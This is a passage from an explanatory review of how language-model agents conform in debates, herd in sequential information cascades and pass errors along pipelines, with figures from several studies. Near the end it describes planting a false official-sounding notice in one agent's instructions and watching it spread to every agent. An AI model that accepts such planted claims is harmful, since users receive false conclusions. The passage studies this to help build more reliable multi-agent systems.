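| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% |

The last column, calculated from the two rates, is the starting accuracy at which harmful and corrective flips cancel out.

### The same flip rates can help or hurt

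On MMLU-Hard, 12.9% of Qwen agents that start out right lose the right answer, and 18.9% of those that start out wrong find it. At these rates, if 40 of 100 agents started out right, about five would lose the right answer and about 11 others would find it, raising the number of right agents to about 46. If 80 started out right, about ten would lose the right answer and only about four others would find it, so the number would fall to about 73.

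In general, let $p$ be the share of agents that start out right, $h$ the share of right answers that agents lose and $c$ the share of wrong answers that they correct. Average individual accuracy changes by

$$c\,(1-p) - h\,p$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below $c/(c+h)$. Qwen corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it loses right ones, but flips at these rates still lower its accuracy when more than 59% of agents start out right. Llama loses right answers at a higher rate than it corrects wrong ones, yet it gains if fewer than 42% start out right.

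Raw counts of flips can be misleading. Accurate agents have many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct, so they may make more harmful flips than corrective ones even if their judgement is good.

### Debates that correct many errors

The results are very different on the logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Each puzzle has knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and a spy, who may do either. Teams, usually of three agents, had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements.

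The team's vote got every role right in 17% of four-character puzzles before the debate and 69% afterwards. For eight-character puzzles, the share rose from 3% to 36%. Agents in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, its members corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% with one team's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

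Agents can check a proposed solution to these puzzles against the statements, so a good argument has a clear advantage over a bad one. This fits the tests with scripted peers, in which reasoning helped mainly on questions whose answers a model could derive. But part of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than from the debate, because the agents first assigned all the roles at once and then went through the characters one by one. Wu and colleagues did not test agents that took the same steps alone.

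### Freezing the first answers

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, track when a group's majority answer changes between right and wrong. In one test, three GLM-4.6 agents debated 200 MMLU-Pro questions. Their first majority vote was right on 152 questions and their last on 151, because six right answers became wrong and five wrong ones became right.

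How often a model revises its answers is a poor predictor of how often it loses a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate (71% and 73%), but Claude lost 2.2% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.5%.

Li and colleagues also used the records of 6,525 debates to calculate what would have happened if every group had kept its first vote, as a group of fully stubborn agents would. Keeping the first vote would have prevented 251 harmful changes and 804 corrective ones, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

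This advantage for debate is much larger than the earlier comparisons with voting suggested. Part of the reason may be how Li and colleagues broke ties. When three agents give three different answers, the scoring rule takes the option that comes first alphabetically. In one subset of the records, about 10% of votes needed this tie-break. Debate gives the agents another chance to form a majority.

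In a follow-up covering 12 multiple-choice settings, agents either debated or revised alone, starting from the same first answers. When ties counted as wrong, debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than revising alone. When ties received partial credit, debate ranged from 1.6 points more accurate to 0.4 points less accurate. Much of the advantage of debate therefore came from settling ties.

In debates among gpt-oss-20b agents on MMLU-Pro, raising reasoning effort from low to medium made groups more likely to keep their majority answer, whether it was right or wrong. The share of right majorities lost fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities corrected fell from 16.0% to 12.2%.

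### Why a flip towards the group need not be conformity

An agent may switch to a peer's answer for several reasons. It may be following the group, or it may have been unsure and likely to answer differently on any second attempt. A request to reconsider may have made it doubt its answer, or it may have read a good argument. The flip rate from an ordinary debate counts all of these switches together.

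*The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with a control in which agents revise after seeing only their own previous answers. The control scored higher for all three models on both tasks, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents scored 48.3% when revising alone and 20.7% when debating.

In another control, agents read solutions to unrelated problems. Qwen scored higher on GSM-Hard after reading these (63.2%) than after reading its peers' solutions to the actual problem (58.8%).

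Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the causes of flips more directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered the contested questions again in three separate trials, each starting from its first answer. In the first it reconsidered alone, in the second it saw its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

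| Trial | Agents that changed their answer | Individual accuracy, contested questions | Accuracy of the vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.3% |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.3% |

More than a third of the agents changed their answer without seeing any peer's answer. Of the 2,436 that changed after seeing their peers' answers, 1,342 (55%) had also changed when reconsidering alone. Without the solitary trial, an experimenter could have attributed all 2,436 changes to peer influence.

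The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On a separate set of difficult science questions, the model changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The rate also varies greatly between models. When reconsidering alone on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus 74%.

Hao and colleagues reserve the term "strict conformity" for agents that keep their answer when reconsidering alone but adopt a peer's answer when they see one. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer alone, 960 (29%) conformed in this sense. Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

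Even 29% probably overestimates the peers' effect. Another 581 agents did the opposite, changing their answer when alone but keeping it when they saw their peers' answers. Some may have kept it because a peer agreed with them, but random variation would also produce such cases, and it would make some other agents look as if they had conformed. Seeing peers' answers raised the overall share of agents that changed their answer by only about ten percentage points.

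### Good arguments and persuasive ones

Reasoning changed more answers but did not reliably improve them. Another 487 agents kept their answer when alone and when shown only their peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning behind it. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

Hao and colleagues also gave models a wrong answer from one peer. They selected cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% of the time when it also saw a plausible argument about the question. Adding the argument raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Generic text that did not address the question had no consistent effect across the three models, which may explain why the vague reasons in the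 scripted tests added so little.

The agents showed some preference for right answers. After adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents with at least one right peer corrected themselves 33% of the time after seeing their peers' answers, while right agents adopted a wrong answer 24% of the time. But about half of the wrong agents that kept their answer when alone had no right peer.

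The gains in individual accuracy did not carry over to the vote. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' answers and reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

Telling agents to be more independent did not detectably improve their accuracy. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top fifth this instruction. In that group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points, but corrective ones fell by 2.1. The same trade-off between Resistance and Receptivity appeared with scripted peers.

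### When an agent makes up its mind

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether agents decide on an answer before they write their reasoning. They ran debates among three copies of a model and compared them with agents that revised alone for the same number of rounds. For each response in which an agent had changed its answer, they then removed the written reasoning and made the agent answer immediately.

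When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answers in debates, their immediate answer, before any written reasoning, already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when they changed answers alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma 4 E4B. Many agents in debates had therefore settled on a new answer as soon as they had read their peers' responses.

The agents may have found their peers' arguments persuasive as they read them, rather than copying answers blindly. For Qwen, peers' reasoning shifted the choice about twice as much as their bare answers did. The test shows when an agent decided, but not whether it had a good reason.

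Batra and colleagues also found direct evidence that agents are attached to their own answers. They swapped the labels on an agent's previous response and a peer's response without changing the text of either, so the quality of the arguments cannot explain the effect of the labels. Labelling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds of its answer, relative to the other one, by about 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

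The attachment was too weak to keep the agents independent. After three rounds, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers with Qwen and Gemma. With Llama, it was 0.5 points more accurate, a difference that could be chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after revising alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When groups that began with a two-to-one split became unanimous, they adopted the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

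In longer debates, the agents' errors became almost identical. After 12 rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that initially disagreed had become unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members revised alone. By the formula for correlated errors, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents, while three that revised alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Unanimity after a long debate is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a single agent's answer.

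## Copying in sequence: information cascades

In a debate, all the agents answer before reading any peer's answer. Agents can also take turns, each answering the same question once after seeing every earlier answer, as when reviewers can see earlier verdicts. The first few answers can then determine all the rest. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently explained why this can happen even if every agent reasons perfectly.

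Banerjee gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, so the second person relies on the 51% chance and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have chosen A with either tip, and so goes to A for the same reason. Everyone else does the same, although the tips together make it almost certain that B is better. If the second person had stubbornly followed the tip for B, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that.

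### How a cascade starts

Suppose agents answer a yes/no question one after another, with no reason to favour either answer in advance. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer with probability 0.7, independently of the others' evidence. Agents see earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

- Agent A has only its own evidence and answers accordingly.
- Agent B can work out A's evidence from A's answer. If B's evidence agrees, B gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and B tosses a coin.
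- If A and B disagree, agent C knows that their evidence conflicts, so C is in the same position as A was. If they agree, C copies them whatever its own evidence. A's answer alone would offset C's evidence, and B's agreement tips the balance.
- After A and B agree, agent D knows that C would have copied them in any case. C's answer tells D nothing, so D copies too, as does every later agent.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. It begins with the first agent whose answer doesn't depend on its own evidence, and in this model it never ends.

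A and B are both right with probability 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.195. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with C and D. The eventual cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247. A sequence of any length ends up right 75.3% of the time, which is worse than a vote of three independent agents (78.4%).

### Following one's own evidence at a tie

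Now suppose agents always follow their own evidence at a tie. A and B are then both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so the cascade is wrong with probability 0.09/0.58 = 0.155. If agents instead always copied at a tie, everyone would repeat A's answer, and the cascade would be wrong with probability 0.3.

This small amount of stubbornness doesn't reduce an agent's own accuracy. At a tie, both answers are equally likely to be right, so B is right 70% of the time overall under all three rules. Only the later agents benefit, because B's answer now reveals B's evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows that if B slightly overestimates its own accuracy, and therefore follows its own evidence at a tie while everyone else tosses a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 0.247 to 0.194.

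### Waiting for a larger lead

Agents could be more stubborn still and copy only once one answer leads by $k$. Until then, every answer reveals one piece of evidence. Take any series of answers that gives the right answer a lead of $k$, and swap right and wrong throughout. The original series has $k$ more right answers than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the swapped one. The chance that the wrong answer reaches the lead first is therefore

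$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

Each agent adds $2p-1$ to the right answer's lead on average, and the average final lead is $k(1-2P_{\text{wrong}})$. Dividing this final lead by $2p-1$ gives the average number of agents that answer before copying begins.

The table shows the results for $p = 0.7$. The case $k = 2$ is the same as following one's own evidence at a tie. In the last row, agents can see all the earlier evidence, so no cascade blocks further learning.

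| Rule | Wrong cascades | Average number of agents before copying | Accuracy of agent 3 | Agent 5 | Agent 10 | Agent 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at a tie | 0.247 | 2.5 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Copy at a lead of 2 | 0.155 | 3.4 | 0.784 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Copy at a lead of 3 | 0.073 | 6.4 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.891 | 0.923 |
| Copy at a lead of 4 | 0.033 | 9.3 | 0.700 | 0.766 | 0.863 | 0.948 |
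| See all earlier evidence | – | – | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.967 |

Waiting for a lead of three before copying makes some early agents less accurate but lets later ones learn more. An agent that sees a lead of two and has conflicting evidence is right 70% of the time if it copies and 30% if it does not. Compared with copying at a lead of two, agents 3 and 5 are less accurate, agent 4 is equally accurate, and every agent from 6 onwards is more accurate. Average individual accuracy is higher in any sequence of at least ten agents. If a system uses only the last answer, early agents' mistakes matter only through what later agents learn from them.

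The same rules apply to overconfident agents. Suppose all agents are right 70% of the time, and each estimates the others' accuracy correctly but overestimates its own. An agent that estimates its own accuracy at 80% follows its own evidence at a tie and copies at a lead of two. An agent that estimates 90% copies only at a lead of three or more, and one that estimates 95% copies only at four or more.

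*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) uses this effect to explain why overconfidence persists in people. Overconfident individuals ignore the herd, so their actions reveal their private information to the group, but they fail more often themselves. The best proportion of them balances these effects and depends on group size, the degree of overconfidence and the accuracy of the information. For example, suppose 10% of the agents in a very long sequence always follow their own evidence, and the other agents know which ones they are. The others can count those independent answers and eventually become almost certain to be right. Average accuracy then approaches 97%, although the stubborn agents are still right only 70% of the time.

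All these gains depend on agents' evidence being right more than half the time. On questions where it is right only 40% of the time, the cascade is wrong with probability 0.69 if agents copy at a lead of two and 0.84 if they wait for a lead of four. Stubbornness also helps less when agents share errors, because each new answer then adds little independent evidence.

### Avoiding the sacrifice

Early agents need not sacrifice accuracy if later ones can see their evidence. A developer could ask each agent to record the answer it reaches alone before it reads the earlier agents' records and gives its best final answer. Later agents would count only the solo answers. In theory, this gives the results in the table's last row, which are at least as good as those of any copying rule at every position.

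Banerjee suggests another remedy: stopping the first few agents from seeing each other's choices. If 11 agents answer separately, their majority is right 92% of the time, and every later agent can benefit from that majority's answer. Without this separation, agents that copy once one answer leads by two are right at most 84.5% of the time.

Fresh evidence can also break a cascade, because a long run of identical answers contains little information. When agents copy at a lead of two, 100 unanimous answers are no stronger evidence than the first two. If the group then receives one piece of public evidence against that answer, as reliable as an agent's own, the next agent whose own evidence also points against it faces a tie. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated this effect for sequences of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, 81% of sequences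 end in the correct cascade. This rises to 86% with an average of one piece of public evidence per sequence, and to 98% with an average of ten.

The order of the agents matters too. If the first agent is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, every later agent should copy the first even when its own evidence conflicts, so the whole sequence is right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for the most accurate agents to go last. In their 2021 survey, they note that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, which reduced the influence of the most senior.

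### Experiments with people

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the theory predicted them, and some settled on the wrong urn.

In longer sequences, people's behavior matched the theory less closely. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues found that cascades repeatedly formed, collapsed and formed again. When the next cascade settled on the other answer, the switch was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

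*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, whereas a rational person would do so whenever the odds were better than even. In the example with 70% accuracy, an agent that sees a lead of two and has conflicting evidence faces odds of 7 to 3 that its evidence is wrong. The average participant would copy at those odds, but only narrowly. This excess stubbornness loses people money when others are right, but it also lets new information keep reaching those who choose later, which helps break wrong cascades.

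### What language models do at a tie

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a task adapted from these experiments. In each trial, a model received one piece of private evidence and the opinions of one to three scripted advisers, then chose between two options and stated its confidence. The prompt included the reliability of the evidence and the advisers. In a medical version, vomiting indicated appendicitis with 66.7% accuracy, and each clinician was also 66.7% accurate.

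The study estimated how much weight models gave to each source. A weight of 1 means the model used the source exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and a lower weight means it underused the source.

| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own evidence | Weight on each adviser | Sided with own evidence at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
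| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |

Models sided with their own evidence in most ties on the investment task but in only a minority on the legal one. In theory, if agents with 70% accuracy always followed their own evidence in ties, the eventual cascade would be wrong 15.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% if they tossed a coin. If they followed their own evidence in 61% of ties, as models did on the investment task, the cascade would be wrong about 23% of the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin.

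The study interprets the high weight on advisers in the legal task as a shift towards following the crowd for its own sake when evidence is weak. But the effect on the models' confidence was small. A weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. The three tasks differed in subject as well as accuracy, so something about the legal setting could have caused the higher weight. Models gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights.

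### The song experiment

Experiments with scripted advisers cannot produce a cascade, because the model's answer never influences anyone else. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let each agent's choices inform the next agent's. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants did not see others' choices. The rest were split into eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds.

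Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs, so that models could not know them from training. The agents received only text. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. The agent saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

The study covered 13 models, with 17 worlds for each model:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts.
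- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw the current counts next to the titles, which were in random order.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents each saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Agents acted one at a time, and every recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent began.

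#### Divergence from independent judgement

Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, $p_i$, with its share in the independent world, $q_i$. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The average across the 13 models was 1.19 under strong influence. For scale, if agents working alone had liked all 48 songs equally, a divergence of 1.19 would correspond to recommendations split evenly among only about 15 of them.

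Every model's recommendations diverged significantly from independent judgement under both weak and strong influence. Models without built-in reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence under strong influence to 0.75.

#### Unpredictable winners

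Worlds that began identically also produced different hits. Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, which is more than the average song's entire share (2.1 points). The average difference between random halves of an independent world was 0.3 points.

Much of the outcome depended on the first 30 agents. The table shows how strongly a song's popularity in an influence world correlated with two predictors, its popularity in the independent world and its popularity among the first 30 agents of the same influence world. For the second predictor, the outcome excludes those 30 agents.

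| Population | Independent world, weak influence | First 30, weak | Independent world, strong influence | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Under strong influence, later agents running Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and the songs' independent appeal hardly mattered. Independent appeal was a better predictor than the early ranking only for GPT-5 under weak influence.

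#### Little self-correction

A herd that starts badly could still recover if later agents tend to choose the songs they would have liked anyway. Hashemi and colleagues therefore split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half matched it better than the earlier half did in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

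The models showed no such consistent recovery. Correlations rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Over 720 agents, the models behaved more like the theory's agents, which never leave a cascade, than like the people in the laboratory, who often broke wrong cascades by sticking to their own evidence. Recovery might still occur in longer sequences.

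#### Comparison with people

On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because the divergence measure rises sharply when a song with a tiny independent share becomes popular, and the models' independent choices were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's.

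The gap is smaller on the other measures. Models without built-in reasoning were somewhat more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. As the table shows, under weak influence reasoning models stayed as close to their independent preferences as people did, and under strong influence they stayed closer.

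The two experiments differ in ways that make an exact comparison doubtful. People listened to music and downloaded it, whereas agents read lyrics and made recommendations. All the agents in a world also used the same model and differed only in persona. But people tend to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order is random, and most of the models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a response to position rather than popularity, in which case people follow each other even less than the figures suggest.

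#### More capable models herd less

More capable models followed the herd less. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines a model's performance on many tasks into one score. The correlation between this score and a model's divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The score's correlations with unpredictability relative to the independent world were about −0.73 and −0.72, respectively.

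These correlations do not show that capability is the cause, since the higher-scoring models were mostly the ones that reason before answering. GPT-5 nano reasons but scored low, and it diverged more under strong influence than the other four reasoning models. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so current models may herd less on this task. But even among the better models tested, lower susceptibility did not guarantee self-correction.

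#### Appeal is not accuracy

The experiment does not measure accuracy, because no song is the correct choice. A song's "intrinsic appeal" is only its popularity among agents of the same model working alone. Moving away from independent judgement can improve accuracy on a factual question. In the theoretical example, copying once one option leads by two raises late agents' accuracy from 70% to 84.5%, although many sequences still settle on the wrong answer.

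Popularity also influenced agents partly by directing their attention. An agent could recommend only the four songs it had chosen to read, so agents might never read a good song with a low count. This problem does not arise when a group answers a question with two or three visible options. The closest practical parallel is a system in which agents use earlier agents' recommendations to choose which documents, products or proposals to examine.

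### Tallies and conversations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour, questions whether reactions to tallies reveal much about social behaviour. It argues that a model reading a line such as "ten others chose A" is not interacting with anyone, because the researcher has fixed the peers' answers in advance. Models may also recognise the experiment and produce the expected result because of it. Six recent models identified the underlying experiment in 65% of cases when shown the instructions from the studies.

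To test the objection, the audit repeated a 2025 herding experiment by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar in a different format. In the original, a model reads how many others chose each option and can then change its answer. The audit instead placed the model in a round-table discussion, where it had to work out the others' views from what they wrote. Herding was weaker in the discussion. A model's odds of changing its answer were 1.54 times as high in the original version. At that ratio, if half the agents changed their answers after reading a tally, about 39% would do so after a discussion.

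The audit concludes that the original herding was probably an artefact of the method, but much of the herding remained after a fall of this size. The discussion also changed two things at once, since it made the majority harder to count and let agents exchange arguments. Agents that converse can still come to agree over a longer period. In Batra and colleagues' 12-round debates, nearly all the groups that began by disagreeing became unanimous.

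The objection applies to the uncertainty study, whose advisers followed a script, but only partly to the song experiment. There, the counts came from the agents' own earlier choices, and influence through a shared environment is real interaction under the audit's criteria. The models might still have recognised a famous experiment, and Hashemi and colleagues report no test for this.

The audit mainly addresses claims about human society and exempts studies concerned only with how groups of machines behave. A developer whose agents see a running count of earlier verdicts needs to know how the agents react to it, even if people in conversation would react differently. If the agents exchange messages instead, experiments with running counts probably overstate how much they will herd.

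## How errors travel along agent pipelines

In an information cascade, every agent answers the same question and has some evidence of its own. In a pipeline, each agent does a different job on its predecessor's output and often has nothing else to go on. In an example from Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, the researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a yearly increase of 8.3% from it, and the writer turns the increase into a story about cost pressure. The reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the report because it is consistent.

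Agents later in a pipeline have no first answer to defend, so scepticism matters instead: how readily they reject or change the work they receive. A sceptical agent catches more errors than a deferential one, but it also wrongly rejects or changes more good work.

### Correcting errors and introducing them

Let $e$ be the share of items that are wrong when they reach a stage. If the stage corrects a wrong item with probability $c$ and turns a right item wrong with probability $m$, the share that leaves it wrong is

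$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,m$$

If each stage makes a correct answer wrong with probability $m$ and corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$, the error rate stops changing at $m/(m+c)$, where new errors and corrections balance. Each stage closes a fraction $m+c$ of the gap between the current error rate and this level. The same calculation applies to harmful and corrective flips in a debate, with rounds in place of stages.

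A long chain of sceptical reviewers ($c = 0.30$, $m = 0.05$) settles at an error rate of 0.143, compared with 0.167 for deferential ones ($c = 0.05$, $m = 0.01$). In shorter chains, the deferential reviewers can have the lower error rate.

| Number of reviews | Sceptical, 5% wrong at first | Deferential, 5% wrong at first | Sceptical, 40% wrong at first | Deferential, 40% wrong at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
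| 1 | 8.3% | 5.7% | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 7.0% | 21.3% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 10.4% | 14.6% | 29.2% |
| 25 | 14.3% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| Unlimited | 14.3% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 16.7% |

If 5% of items start out wrong, the deferential reviewers do better than the sceptical ones for up to 25 reviews, far more than most pipelines contain. Neither kind is worth adding at that error rate, since both spoil more items than they correct. If 40% start out wrong, the sceptical reviewers do better from the first review.

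Which reviewer is better at each stage depends on the error rate of the incoming work. The sceptical reviewer corrects 25 more of every 100 wrong items but spoils four more of every 100 right ones, so it is the better choice when more than 13.8% of incoming items are wrong.

The model holds $c$ constant along the chain, but in a real pipeline $c$ probably falls, because later agents have less to check the work against.

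### Following wrong figures through a report

Singh and Pawar measured this by planting 346 wrong figures in the researcher's answers to 140 questions about company filings. They shifted dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then checked each agent's text for suspicious claims without access to the filings. In a separate experiment, a program compared the figures with reference values after each of the first three agents and attached corrections for the next agent.

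| Text written by | Planted figures that GPT-4o flagged | Still in the text, no checks | Still in the text, check after each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Singh and Pawar interpret the falling rate in the first column as errors becoming harder to recognise. But part of the fall may simply be due to agents dropping planted figures, which GPT-4o then cannot flag but which are still included in the percentages. Without checks, about four in ten planted figures had disappeared by the final report, most of them at the writing stage. The two experiments used different models, so the rate cannot be corrected exactly from these columns. A wrong conclusion may also remain after the figure behind it is dropped, and the count of surviving figures would not capture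 this.

Even the researcher's own text was hard to check without sources. The best of five models flagged 87% of the planted figures and the worst 51%. Dollar amounts were harder to catch than percentages, because a cost that is 13% too high still looks normal for a large company. These rates don't account for false alarms, so a model that flagged every figure would score 100%.

### Why the final check helped so little

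Checks between agents cut the share of surviving errors from 60.7% to 16.2%. When the same check ran after the reviewer, the share was 58.4%. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether there is one.

However, no agent ran after the final check to correct the errors it found. The check could not change the report, so the 2.3-point difference from no checking must be variation between runs. The experiment shows the value of a check that leads to a correction, but it did not test a final check that sends the report back for revision.

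Singh and Pawar also model the pipeline as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of passing the next handoff depends only on its current form. The error starts as a raw wrong figure, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and is finally invisible. They estimate that it has a 24.6% chance of escaping the check at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Multiplying these gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, compared with the measured 16.2%.

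These probabilities overstate how quickly checking becomes less effective, because later checks ran on text that earlier ones had already partly cleaned. The third check flagged 10.7% of all the planted figures, but only 24.6% remained by then. Of the figures still present at each check, the three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43%. Checking does seem to get harder once the figures are part of a narrative, but it was almost as effective at the second handoff as at the first.

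The second check was also needed because agents often ignored the first. The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted figures, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's text. After the second check, the writer removed about two thirds of those that remained, compared with under a third without any checks.

The program raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions, but it had the reference values, which a reviewer in practice would not have. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. A judge rated the reports 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for those with a final check. Reports with no checks scored 4.16 even though the final check changed nothing, so chance could account for much of the apparent loss. The judge had no sources, so it could not reward accuracy.

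### From one false notice to a consensus

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how a single false claim comes to look like agreement among agents. They tested teams of three or four agents in six common software frameworks, and several teams included a reviewer. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did.

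The final agreement contains no more evidence than the one notice did. But the agents' deference was not obviously a mistake, because an agent is supposed to trust its instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, the claims rarely reached the final output in most settings, although in the worst setting they reached it 46.7% of the time. Claims that sounded like official policy spread much more widely, so how far an error travels depends heavily on how authoritative its source appears.

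To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues use an equation for the probability $s_i$ that agent $i$ has adopted the claim:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j\big(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

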